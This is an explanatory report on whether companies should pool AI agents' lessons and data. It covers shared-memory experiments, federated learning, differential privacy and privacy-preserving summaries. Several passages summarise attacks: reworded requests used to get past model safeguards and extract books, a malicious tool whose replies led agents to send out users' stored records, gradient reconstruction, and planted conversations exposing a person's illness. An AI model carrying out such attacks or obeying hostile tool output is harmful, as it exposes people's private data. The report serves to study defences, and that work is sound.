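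The newsletter Pathways AI argues that large companies will have more power than AI providers in the long run, because they own knowledge about their work that AI still lacks. They have reason to keep it to themselves, since a model trained on it could help competitors and reduce their profits. Large companies also gain from combining models from different providers, and can give the same written notes to Claude and ChatGPT. Alder's notes therefore protect against lock-in, although they may not capture the skills that most need training.

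The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's retention rule partly tested exclusion, because customers had to accept storage of their data, though not training on it, to use the best models. Pathways AI claims, without giving figures, that most enterprises did without Claude Fable 5 because of the rule, even though it was much more capable than the models they had. It also notes that high prices and slow approval keep companies on older models, so the rule may be only part of the reason. Still, Anthropic soon relaxed it for eligible customers. If customers resisted storage that strongly, they would probably resist training more, at least while good alternatives existed.

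Providers have offered free API credits to customers who share data. In the ten-bank example, a credit is a discount, and it would change a bank's decision only if it were worth more than what the bank would lose by sharing. A start-up with few secrets and a large AI bill might accept a credit that would hardly interest Alder. Free and low-cost individual plans that allow training by default may likewise work because most individuals have no competitor who would profit from their chats.

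Companies can also use their data to train their own models. Ropes & Gray note that old records may become more valuable for this purpose, which gives their owners another reason not to share them. According to Pathways AI, some investors buy many companies and combine their data so that one AI system can learn from them all. The owner then need not worry about rivals within the group. Ownership also matters in the proposed Willow Bridge judgment, whose ban on pooling covers properties with different owners. If secrecy and competition law prevent independent companies from pooling data, they may encourage mergers, though regulators can block those too.

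Pathways AI also speculates that companies might sell trained models or stores of notes to one another. In the ten-bank example, Alder could sell its lessons to each of the other nine for €0.15 million. It would receive €1.35 million, more than the €1 million it lost by sharing, and each buyer would still gain €0.05 million. But a buyer can hardly judge the value of a secret lesson before seeing it, and has little reason to pay afterwards.

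### How human workers carry lessons between firms

Long before companies had AI, employees who changed jobs could carry secrets from one company to another. American law lets workers take part of what they have learned with them. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined* says that facts an employee learns at work can be trade secrets, even if the employee has only memorised them, but it distinguishes such facts from the employee's personal skills.

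A June 2026 ruling gave employers some freedom to ask new hires about their past work. Elon Musk's X.AI had sued OpenAI after eight X.AI employees moved there. The judge dismissed the case because asking new hires about earlier projects does not amount to encouraging them to steal secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

Contracts limit the skills an AI agent can take from one customer to another more than the law limits the skills a worker can take from one employer to another. An engineer who spends a year tracing failed payments at Alder can use that skill in a new job at Birch. When an agent does the same work, what it learns stays in Alder's notes, and the provider's promise not to train covers general skills as well as secrets.

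The closest human parallel to separating AI agents by customer is the non-compete agreement, which bars employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave. Economists have linked stricter enforcement of these agreements to less patenting. If patenting falls because fewer ideas move between firms, separating AI agents could slow invention too. But it may instead fall because fewer workers start companies or find jobs that suit them better. Patents are also a poor measure of everyday improvements, such as a better retry order.

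People can still carry knowledge between agents that are kept separate. An Alder engineer who has watched the bank's agents trace failed payments for a year may learn how they do it, and can then take a job at Birch.

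## Experiments that compare shared with separate agent memory

The effect of sharing agents' notes is easier to measure than how much an engineer who changes jobs helps her new employer, because researchers can give the same agents the same tasks and change only whose notes they may read. In four studies from 2026, agents usually did better when they could use other users' lessons. The average benefit ranged from almost nothing to more than ten percentage points.

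### How a trajectory becomes a lesson

Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, describe MIXUA, a memory system they developed at Amazon Web Services. After an agent finishes a task, MIXUA turns the trajectory into lessons in three steps:

1. A language model splits the trajectory into a reusable part and a protected part. The protected part holds personal details and preferences.
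2. Two separate writers, also language models, turn these parts into lessons. The writer that sees protected material can write only to the user's own memory.
3. Each lesson consists of a situation in which it applies, the advice itself and a record of where it came from. The writers know whether the task's automatic tests passed, so they can also learn from failures.

When an agent starts a new task, the system uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) to compare the instructions with the situations in its store. It then adds the closest matches to the agent's context until they reach a length limit.

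One of the study's cases resembles the fault in the payments library. After one user's agent solved a task about file errors in the programming language Dart, MIXUA stored the lesson that Dart's file operations already raise a suitable error, which the program should pass on. In the next round, another user's agent received the same task. It passed all three runs with the lesson, but without memory, it failed all three because it tried to create a kind of error that Dart doesn't let programs create directly.

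MIXUA assigns each lesson to one of four groups of readers. In this study, an "agent" is a model plus the software that runs it, such as Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code.

- *One user with one agent* suits a request that applies to a single agent, such as asking a wordy one for short replies.
- *One user with any agent* suits general preferences, such as a document format.
- *All users of one agent* suits advice about mistakes that this agent tends to make.
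- *Everyone* suits facts such as a defect in a public software library.

### Five users and seven agents

Wang and colleagues paired five invented users with seven agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The pairs worked on programming, spreadsheet and other computer tasks from public benchmarks. They made 171 attempts in each of three rounds, and MIXUA updated its memory after each round. For comparison, the researchers ran the same agents without memory and with memory stores that had only one group of readers.

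The table shows the gain in pass rate compared with using no memory, for the second and third rounds, averaged over three runs. The third column covers tasks that only other users, working with other agents, had tried before.

| Who can read the lessons | Gain on all tasks (points) | Gain on tasks only others had tried (points) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user with one agent | 4.3 | 1.6 | $0.60 |
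| One user with any agent | 8.8 | 3.3 | $1.24 |
| All users of one agent | 5.1 | 3.3 | $0.66 |
| Everyone, in one store | 11.5 | 8.9 | $1.77 |
| Four levels, cheaper version | 14.0 | 10.7 | $1.22 |
| Four levels, best version | 16.3 | 13.9 | $3.43 |

The common store gained 7.2 points more than the most private one. But a user whose own agents shared a store got more than half of that extra gain without receiving anything from other users. This matters for Alder, which can already let all its agents read the same notes. A user's own store helped much less on tasks that only other users had tried.

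Agents with the shared store also needed fewer steps, an average of 11.4 per task, compared with 14.8 for agents with no memory and for agents with the most private store.

The four-level system outperformed the common store for several reasons. Its best version gave agents about 61,000 characters of lessons per task, compared with 40,000 from the common store. Length alone does not explain the lead, because a version with only 23,000 characters still gained 13.1 points, more than the common store's 11.5. Another reason is that the common store learned only from the reusable part of each trajectory. When the researchers let it use the protected part as well, its gain rose to 13.2 points, but in 5.5% of checks one user's preferences then appeared in memory that another user could read.

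The common store's main weakness was user preferences. In the first round, each user asked for a particular file name, date format and set of sections, and ruled out certain markup. Users never repeated these requests. Agents with the common store later met 11% of the requirements, no more than agents without memory. Agents with the best four-level version met 89%.

To test privacy, the researchers gave every user an invented identity, with details such as a social security number and facts about health, religion and friends. They used real people's answers to a 2014 Pew survey to decide which of these facts each user considered private. They left the facts in ordinary-looking files near the agents' work, such as a half-finished loan application. Agents using the four-level system opened such files in 11% to 26% of attempts. The researchers checked each of the system's four versions about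 18,000 times for private facts placed where others could read them. They found none in three versions and four cases in the fourth. All the checks looked for exact wording, but only a fifth also used a language model to look for paraphrases, so they may have missed some leaks.

The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 92.1% of tasks without memory and gained only 3.3 points from the four-level system. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna started at 62.0% and gained 22.7 points. Better models may benefit less from other users' lessons, but Opus 5 could have gained at most 7.9 points on these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also strong at 80.1%, gained 16.8 points, eliminating more than four-fifths of its failures. Testing on harder tasks would show whether the benefit shrinks as models improve.

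### Tasks that nobody had tried

Most of these results come from repeated tasks. In the second round, 149 of the 171 attempts were at a task that some pair had already tried in the first, and the third round was similar. An agent could therefore benefit from a note about the same problem it was solving. Customers sometimes meet identical problems, as Alder and Birch did, but probably less often than in these rounds.

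Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test of eight rounds, each with 60 tasks drawn at random from a pool of 546. After the first round, nearly two-thirds of attempts were at tasks that no pair had tried before.

| Who can read the lessons | Gain on tasks nobody had tried (points) | Gain on tasks somebody had tried (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One user with one agent | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Everyone, in one store | 5.5 | 13.9 |
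| Four levels | 10.1 | 13.9 |

The common store's advantage over private memory shrank from 11.5 points to 3 on new tasks. The four-level system kept an advantage of 7.6 points, but the test compared only its best version and used two random draws of tasks.

The gains on new tasks also varied greatly with the type of work. They were largest for adding features to open-source software, where the common store raised the pass rate by 23.3 points and the four-level system raised it by 22.4. Many of those tasks involve the same few software projects, so a lesson about a project can help with another task in it. On programming-contest puzzles, which have less in common, the common store lowered the pass rate by 2.4 points and the four-level system raised it by 3.7, but neither change was statistically significant. Much of the banks' software is also public, so their agents' repair work may be closer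 to adding features to open-source software than to solving contest puzzles.

A third test was less favourable to sharing. The researchers stopped all learning after the three scheduled rounds and gave the agents 20 tasks that none had seen. The most private memory gained 6.2 points, the common store 8.0, and the four-level versions between 5.0 and 9.4. Some of the private memory's gain may come from remembered preferences instead of technical lessons, because reminding an agent of its user's document preferences was enough to raise the pass rate by 3.1 to 5.0 points. Even so, the test suggests that keeping memories separate can reduce the gain on new tasks by as little as two or three points.

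### The same work spread over more users

A provider has many more than five customers. Wang and colleagues repeated the random test with 20 and 100 users, keeping the number of tasks the same. The table gives the gain over using no memory, in percentage points.

| Users | One user with one agent | Everyone, in one store | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 10.9 |
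| 100 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 5.8 |

The common store gained about as much with 100 users as with five, because it received lessons from the same amount of work either way. Private memory had very little to draw on with 100 users. Five users and seven agents make 35 pairs, so 480 attempts come to about 14 per pair. With 100 users there are 700 pairs and fewer than one attempt per pair on average, so many agents would have started with no earlier experience of working for the user they were assigned.

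Private memory gained almost nothing even with five users, so the results don't show it getting much worse as the number of users rises. Each row of the table also comes from only one random draw of tasks. With five users, the gain from private memory was 1.0 point in the first draw but averaged 2.4 over two draws, so the second must have given nearly 4. Differences of a point or two between rows could easily be chance. The gap of about seven points between private memory and the common store is more convincing because it appears at all three group sizes.

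With 100 users, the four-level system did worse than the common store, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test does not show whether 100 busy customers would teach one another more than five would, because the total amount of experience did not grow with the number of users. The models of group size discussed earlier suggest that they would, with each added customer helping less than the last.

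Even 100 users of this kind are a poor model of 100 companies, because each user made about five attempts in the whole test, while a bank's agents might make thousands a day.

### What sharing adds when users have experience of their own

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, made a comparison closer to the choice Alder faces. They gave each user a *local memory* of that user's own lessons and preferences, then measured what other users' lessons added. Their system, ShareMem, first combines similar lessons within each user's memory. It then merges any changes into a shared pool, replacing details such as a user's favourite format with advice to look up the current user's own. An agent can read up to five lessons at a time in total from the local memory and the shared pool.

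ShareMem beat local memory on average with all four models the researchers tried, but by much less than MIXUA's headline figures:

- On Mind2Web, which tests agents on recorded web pages, the share of correct steps rose by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points.
- On VitaBench 2.0, which simulates deliveries, shop visits and travel bookings, average success rose by 1.3 to 2.5 points.
- On MemoryCode, which tests whether an agent still follows a user's coding rules after many sessions, the score rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points on a scale of 100.

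Even the web results came from conditions that favoured sharing. Hu and colleagues gave each website's training examples to one user and its test tasks to another, so no user's local memory covered the site they were working on. In further runs with one model, they divided the same examples more evenly. The benefit of sharing fell from 4.1 points to 1.3 when users had local experience of the same site for about half of the test tasks, and to −0.1 when they had it for almost all of them.

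How much Alder and Birch lose by keeping agent memory separate therefore depends on how much their experience overlaps. If both banks repair payments programs every day, each will soon have its own notes on the common faults, and sharing will mostly save the time needed to discover them. A small bank that installs a new payments system once in five years has no such notes and could gain much more from sharing.

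The quality of the lessons also matters. The web results used correct human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with an agent's own attempts, including failed ones, ShareMem's score fell by 5.9 points and local memory's by 1.5, which cut the advantage of sharing from 4.7 points to 0.3. One likely reason is that shared lessons were usually about the right website, so errors in them did more damage than errors in less relevant notes.

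Keeping only successful attempts helps, but it leaves fewer lessons. In another test, agents began with empty memories and learned only from attempts above a set success rate. Sharing memories raised scores by 0.7 points when the threshold was 50% and by nearly 3 points when it was 90%. The gain was larger at 90% because local memories held very few lessons, while the shared pool still covered more than twice as many websites. With either shared or local memories, these agents scored well below those that had learned from human demonstrations.

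On MemoryCode, the researchers compared ShareMem with a version that kept adding shared lessons and never revised or deleted them. ShareMem gave better results in all three groups of 20 users, with much smaller pools. Its pools ended with 40, 17 and 1 lessons, while the other version accumulated between 462 and 493. Hundreds of near-copies add little when an agent can read only five lessons.

### Harm from other users' preferences

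A practice that suits one customer can be wrong for others. Suppose Alder requires the names of test functions to start with one word, and Birch requires another. If a shared note includes Alder's rule, Birch's agent could follow it and write code that works but that Birch rejects.

Hu and colleagues measured this interference by letting agents see other users' preferences as well as their lessons. The system labelled these preferences with their owners, told agents to treat them only as hints, and reserved seven of ten places for the current user's own preferences. All four models still had lower average success on VitaBench than with ShareMem. On MemoryCode, Google's Gemma 4 scored 50.1 with everyone's preferences, 57.6 with ShareMem, and 56.9 with only its own user's preferences and no lessons.

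When the researchers removed the places reserved for a user's own preferences, preferences from other users' similar requests displaced them. Fewer than two of the ten preferences an agent saw belonged to its own user, and performance fell further.

Agents directly applying another person's preferences explains only a small part of the harm. The researchers had a language model examine failed tasks in which agents had seen other people's preferences. In 3.5% of these failures on VitaBench and 3.4% on MemoryCode, the model confirmed in three separate judgments that the agent had failed because it applied somebody else's preference. The figure for Gemma on MemoryCode was 10.7%. The test required clear evidence, so it could have missed cases where irrelevant preferences only distracted the agent.

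Wang and colleagues found a similar division between skills and preferences. When they gave agents the wrong user's personal memory, the pass rate hardly changed, so technical knowledge carried over between users. But the agents met only 21% to 33% of their own user's preferences. Interference is therefore a reason to sort lessons before sharing them, but only a weak reason to keep them all separate.

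### Exchanging lessons without trajectories

A provider that collects every customer's trajectories can extract the lessons itself. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillClaw, a 2026 system whose users upload their full trajectories to a central server. The server summarises them into one library of skills and sends it to everyone. A *skill* here is a file of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with small programs attached. Alder would have to give the provider its source code and client records and let the provider decide what was safe to share.

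FederatedSkill, the system that Yang and colleagues built, moves that decision to the user's side. It is named after federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only updates. After a task, the user's own model writes a *patch*, a list of proposed changes to the skill library. The model is instructed to leave out names, numbers and one-off results. The patch goes to the server with a short summary and a score for the task. An agent on the server compares the patches and prepares a different library for each user, since instructions that suit one model may work poorly for another.

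Yang and colleagues tested shared agent memory with three users on 20 families of office tasks, such as planning production and checking accounts. When all three used the same model, the average success rate rose from 37.4% to 45.8%. With three different models it rose by 5.8 points on average, and when the software around the models differed as well, by 4.8 points. The paper's headline figure, a gain of "up to" 44.4%, is the largest improvement by one model on one family of tasks. Its figures for data traffic are for the run with the best result in each family, which suggests that some of the reported gains may be the best of several attempts.

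In one task, a shared patch helped an agent avoid counting demand twice. The task was to plan a factory's output from a combined figure of 598.24 for overdue orders and the first week's demand. An agent that had learned alone entered the whole amount as overdue orders, then added the week's demand of 98.24 again. The agent with the shared library followed its instructions and subtracted the demand first. Another user's agent, running on a different model, had written that rule several rounds earlier and then reworded it to cover any starting week.

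Patches could also do harm. After four rounds of comparing data records, one library contained a list of field names for retail, universities and other domains the agents had encountered. The next task concerned computer hardware, a domain not on the list. The agent that had received the list used general names from it and failed, though its instructions contained the right names. Another user's agent, which had not received the list, passed.

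To check privacy, Yang and colleagues identified 1,123 sensitive items in a sample of trajectories. About 5% of them appeared in the patches that users sent to the server, and 0.09% appeared in the updates that the server sent back. An ordinary summary of the same trajectories revealed 52%. The server's operator therefore learned more than other users did, but far less than it would have from the trajectories.

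*FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on how much a group loses by withholding trajectories. The system borrows from Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Each user sends a small set of changes to named rules, along with a summary of what went wrong during the round. One language model first replaces sensitive details with placeholders. Another then checks the result against a list of private values taken from that user's data and returns it for correction if it finds a match. The server merges the changes into one shared document. All users then test the new version on their private examples, and the server adopts it only if the combined score is no lower than before.

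The researchers gave ten users three kinds of question, on general knowledge, mathematics and scanned documents, and repeated the test with three models. The shared document outperformed separate learning in all nine combinations of question type and model, by 4.3 points on average. Pooling all the users' data in one place outperformed separate learning by an average of 5.3 points, calculated from the published results. Sharing only the filtered changes therefore kept about four-fifths of the benefit of pooling everything.

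In one of the nine combinations, separate learning scored 2 points lower than no learning. Rules that an agent derives from one user's few examples may not hold for other questions, even that user's own. Sharing can correct this because the group adopts a rule only after it works for other people too.

These tasks were mostly questions with short answers. A brief set of changes could miss far more of a trajectory that records three hours of repair work, so withholding that trajectory may lose more useful information. The researchers also didn't compare their system directly with SkillClaw. Still, FedSkillGit's results weaken the case that Alder must hand over its raw records before Birch can learn anything useful from them.

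### From invented users to rival banks

All four studies divide experience among individual users, but contracts divide it among companies. To measure how much the contracts reduce performance, researchers would have to give each company a full internal memory and then add lessons from its competitors. Hu and colleagues came closest by varying how much local experience users had, and their results suggest that large companies would lose less than MIXUA's gap between 4.3 and 11.5 points.

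The invented users also had no business secrets. MIXUA's privacy labels cover personal facts, and FedSkillGit's second check looks for particular values from a user's data. The order in which Alder retries failed payments is neither a personal fact nor such a value, so a system of this kind might well offer it to everyone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot express a secret that belongs to a team. If Alder had to review each lesson for commercial value, it would share fewer lessons, more slowly, and the measured gains would shrink.

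The users also had no reason to cheat. Yang and colleagues assume a trusted group and leave malicious patches for later work, and Wang and colleagues did not test defences against people who submit misleading lessons. Birch could withhold its own lessons or, worse, submit advice that wasted its rival's time. FedSkillGit would reject a change that lowered the group's combined score, but it relies on users to report their scores honestly.

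In each experiment, a single research team ran the whole system and could see everything in it. MIXUA reads complete trajectories before it separates the protected parts, so its operator would need access that many business customers refuse to give. FederatedSkill and FedSkillGit avoid this by filtering on the user's side, but they depend on each user's model to detect sensitive information.

Benchmarks also provide quick, reliable feedback on whether the work succeeded, which companies often lack. A test can confirm within minutes that a program passes, but Alder may not know for weeks whether a new way of tracing payments misses some of them. In the meantime, a shared memory could spread the method to other banks. Hu and colleagues' results with failed attempts suggest that such errors could quickly cancel the benefit.

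The evidence is therefore strongest for technical lessons, like the library fault, that reach people who have not yet met the problem. Several research teams, working with many models, repeatedly found that other users' notes raised success rates in such cases. If a method gives one bank an advantage over another, the experiments measure at most what the other bank would gain from it, and not what the first would lose or whether it would agree to share.

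## Tests of methods that pool learning without exposing records

If written notes can't convey a skill such as tracing failed payments, the provider would have to train a shared model on many banks' records, and the model might later reveal parts of them to strangers. Researchers have developed several ways to learn from many customers' records while keeping them hidden. In tests, some of these methods leaked private information, and those with the strongest privacy guarantees made the results less useful.

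### How records escape from models and memories

A model has *memorised* a text if training left enough of it in the weights for someone to recover it. Getting the model to output the text is *extraction*. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. With the settings that worked best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked. To get past the safeguards of the other two, the researchers tried 258 altered versions of the request for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1.

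Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is probably copied and quoted many times in a model's training data, but Alder's session from Monday would appear only once.

Repetition can also make models more likely to reveal private details. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the words that preceded a detail and checked whether it produced the detail. LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B revealed at least half of the details that had appeared ten times. Gemma-3-1B reached half only for details that had appeared 50 times. VaultGemma-1B, which Google had originally trained with a privacy method described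 below, did not reach half at any number of repetitions tested.

Part of the fine-tuning taught the models to pick out personal details from text, which probably made extraction easier. The pattern should still worry Alder, because a large client's account number might appear in hundreds of its agents' sessions.

A model can also output a training text that it has not memorised. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), capable models will copy text from the prompt, so researchers should compare training texts with similar ones the model never saw. This concern barely applies to Noor and colleagues' results, because their prompts did not contain the missing phone numbers and a model could rarely guess one.

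Refusing to pool would not make Alder's records safe either. Many services tie each user's agent memory to that user's identity, which stops other users, such as Birch, from reading it. A dishonest tool supplier could still collect the records, because agents often include stored details in the requests they send to outside tools, such as a booking service. In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a malicious tool whose replies led agents to look up more records and send those as well. In simulations with agents running on GPT-5-mini, the tool collected 80.0% of the stored records when it could act without limit, and 47.0% when users triggered it only 20 times.

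### Training together without sending records

In *federated learning*, Alder, Birch and other banks can train a shared model while each keeps its own records:

1. The provider sends every bank the current weights.
2. Each bank's computers work out, from its own records, how changing each weight would affect the model's errors. The result is a *gradient*, a list with one number for each weight.
3. Each bank sends its gradient to the provider.
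4. The provider averages the gradients, adjusts the shared weights and starts another round.

If *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the gradients of *n* banks, one round is

new weights = old weights − η × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*

where η sets the size of the step.

A gradient can reveal a lot about the text it was computed from. In many language models, part of the gradient has a row for each token in the vocabulary, and only the rows for tokens in the bank's text are nonzero. Anyone who sees those rows knows which words the records contained, and other parts of the gradient give clues to their order. *TIGER* (2026) recounts that researchers first reconstructed images from gradients and later extended the attacks to text. The banks could send less by training only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model. But *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large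 Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that works on adapters too.

*Secure aggregation* hides each bank's gradient from the provider, which learns only the total. In a simplified version, Alder and Birch secretly agree on a random number, say 500. Suppose Alder's gradient for one weight is 3 and Birch's is 5. Alder adds the random number and sends 503, while Birch subtracts it and sends −495. The provider adds the two and gets 8, the correct total, but can't tell what either bank contributed. With more banks, every pair agrees on its own random number, and these all cancel out in the total.

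This also makes sabotage harder to catch, because the provider can't inspect Birch's gradient separately to see whether it would damage the model.

The total can still reveal what a single bank sent. If only Alder and Birch take part, Alder can subtract its own 3 from 8 and learn that Birch sent 5. With more banks, the same subtraction gives Alder only the sum of the other banks' gradients.

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant can sometimes recover other participants' sentences from such a sum. The attacker follows the rules and sees only what every participant receives. It generates likely sentences, calculates the gradient each would have produced, and keeps those that fit the total. It then subtracts their gradients, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find, and repeats.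 The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other participants' sentences exactly, and every sentence it reported was correct. Because the attack uses only the combined update, secure aggregation alone would not stop it.

The combined updates in this experiment were small, however. The 80.2% figure comes from updates with up to four times as many tokens as the model's *hidden dimension*, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, that is about 16,000 tokens, which a single long agent session can exceed. Combining thousands of sessions in each update would probably make the attack harder. But earlier attacks couldn't recover anything exactly even from updates of this size, so banks can't safely assume that future attacks will fail on larger ones.

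### A limit on what any result can reveal

*Differential privacy* puts a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one contribution, however clever the attacker. The method requires randomness, so that the same data can produce different results. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the usual definition. Let *M* be the procedure, which might train a model or write a summary. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

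Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the largest factor by which one record can change the probability of a result. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit.

Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 1% chance that the provider trained on Ana Ruiz's complaint about her missing rent, and then studies the finished model. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.1, the journalist can justifiably raise that estimate to at most about 1.1%. The limit is about 7% with ε = 2 and about 60% with ε = 5, though a real attack may reveal much less.

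*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two properties of differential privacy. Analysing the trained model can't weaken its privacy guarantee, so customers can query it as often as they like. But privacy losses add up when the provider uses the same records again. Four models trained on the same records at ε = 2 each would have a combined ε of up to 8.

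To train a model with differential privacy, the provider changes how it calculates each update:

1. It computes a separate gradient for each record.
2. It *clips* each gradient. If the gradient's length is greater than a limit *C*, the provider shrinks it to *C*, so that no record can have an unusually large effect.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with a spread of σ*C*, where σ is the *noise multiplier*.
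4. It divides by the number of records, adjusts the weights and updates a running total of the privacy loss.

Clipping limits each record's effect, and noise hides what remains. Noor and colleagues tested how much each contributes. With clipping alone, it took 50 repetitions instead of 10 for LLaMA-3.2-1B to reveal half of the private details, and 20 instead of 10 for Gemma-2-2B. Clipping did not change the number of repetitions needed for Gemma-3-1B. When the researchers added noise to reach ε = 5, they could extract no details from any of the four models, even at 50 repetitions.

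### One record or the whole firm

The guarantee in that experiment covers one training example at a time, so a bank that contributes many records needs to know how well it protects them all together.

Suppose the provider trains with ε = 0.1 for each record, and Alder contributes 200 records. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the general rule that ε is multiplied by *k* for a fact that affects *k* records, so Alder's ε is 20. One record could make a result at most 1.1 times as likely, but Alder's records together could make it 485 million times as likely. The δ grows as well, so a per-record value of one in ten billion becomes 0.46 for all 200 records. At these values, the guarantee gives Alder hardly any protection.

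This problem affects the kind of secret Alder cares about. If all 200 records show the order in which Alder's agents retry failed payments, removing any one of them would barely change the model, because it could still learn the order from the other 199. The provider could therefore keep its promise about every record while the model learned the retry order.

The rule gives a worst case, and real attacks can reveal far less. Noor and colleagues could not extract a phone number that appeared 50 times in their data, even though its combined ε of 250 gives no meaningful guarantee. But they tested only attackers who prompt the model without access to its weights. A bank that relied on such results would be assuming that nobody will find a better attack.

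The provider could instead protect the whole firm. It would combine all of Alder's records into one contribution, clip that contribution to length *C*, and do the same for every other firm. After dividing by the number of firms, *n*, it is left with noise of

σ*C* / *n*

in each number of the average. The noise needed to hide one firm is the same however many take part, so a larger group dilutes it more. With 200 firms, the noise is 10,000 times as large as with two million individual users at the same setting.

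The table shows the effect on a model with a billion weights when σ and *C* are both 1. The third column combines the noise in all the weights into a single length. Clipping limits the average contribution, which contains everything the model can learn in that step, to a length of at most 1.

| Who contributes | Noise in each number | Typical length of the noise | Greatest length of the average contribution |
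|---|---|---|---|
| 200 firms | 0.005 | 158 | 1 |
| 2 million users | 0.0000005 | 0.016 | 1 |

Training with 200 firms is somewhat less hopeless than it looks from the table, because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels out over many steps, while useful changes accumulate. The provider could also train a small adapter with a million weights instead of a billion, which would reduce the length of the noise from 158 to 5.

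Collecting more records from each firm would make its contribution more accurate but would not reduce the noise. Clipping would also prevent a bank with a million sessions from having more influence than one with a thousand.

Differential privacy therefore suits services with huge numbers of individual users. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) gives predictive text as an example of private federated learning across people's devices. A provider with only hundreds of business customers would have to accept much more noise or a weaker guarantee.

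### The cost in accuracy

The largest test of private training among these studies used VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that Google trained from the start with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table compares the model's percentage scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
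|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team concluded that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's older Gemma 2 design and training recipe rather than from private training. The loss among these four tests is greatest in general knowledge. This fits how the method works, since a fact that appears in only a few documents is hard to distinguish from the private details that the noise must hide.

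The protection prevented memorisation as far as Google could measure. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million samples of training text, compared its continuations with the next 50 tokens of each, and found no exact or near copies. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text.

VaultGemma's guarantee, with an ε of 2, covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately, so the combined ε for a short document with seven copies could be 14. A 100,000-token record of Alder's repair work would fill 98 sequences and have a combined ε of 196.

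Training also required batches of about 518,000 sequences per update to dilute the noise. If the protected unit were a firm instead of a sequence, 200 firms could supply a batch of only 200.

Fine-tuning an existing model needs less data. Noor and colleagues found that the accuracy loss at ε = 5 varied from model to model. Lin and colleagues' survey also includes a fine-tuning method that clips and adds noise for each user instead of each record. The same technique could protect a firm, but the dilution problem would remain.

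### Private summaries of AI use

A provider can also summarise groups of similar conversations, as Anthropic does with its Clio system, and so learn from customers without training on their records. In Anthropic's own tests, reported in the paper *Clio*, the system reconstructed the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy, and an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the summaries.

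Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design studies with it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the safeguards. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from individual accounts, and the researchers received only summaries and counts. Anthropic's staff reviewed the descriptions before release and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then tried for two weeks to identify users and could not identify any.

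The specialists did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, since the project had many unrelated users, but it still plans to reduce the risk by requiring many more users in each group. That change would make Alder's lesson even less likely to appear.

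The pilot excluded data from Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it does not show how well the safeguards would protect a bank. Anthropic does treat commercial secrets as worth protecting, and its list of harms includes linking a recognisable organisation to a non-public activity, such as an unannounced product.

*CLIOPATRA* reports a more successful attack on a copy of Clio that the researchers ran on their own computers. They mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real chats, then planted others designed to draw a target's illness into the published summary. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker identified the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guesses made without the summaries. With Qwen models, the figure was 81%.

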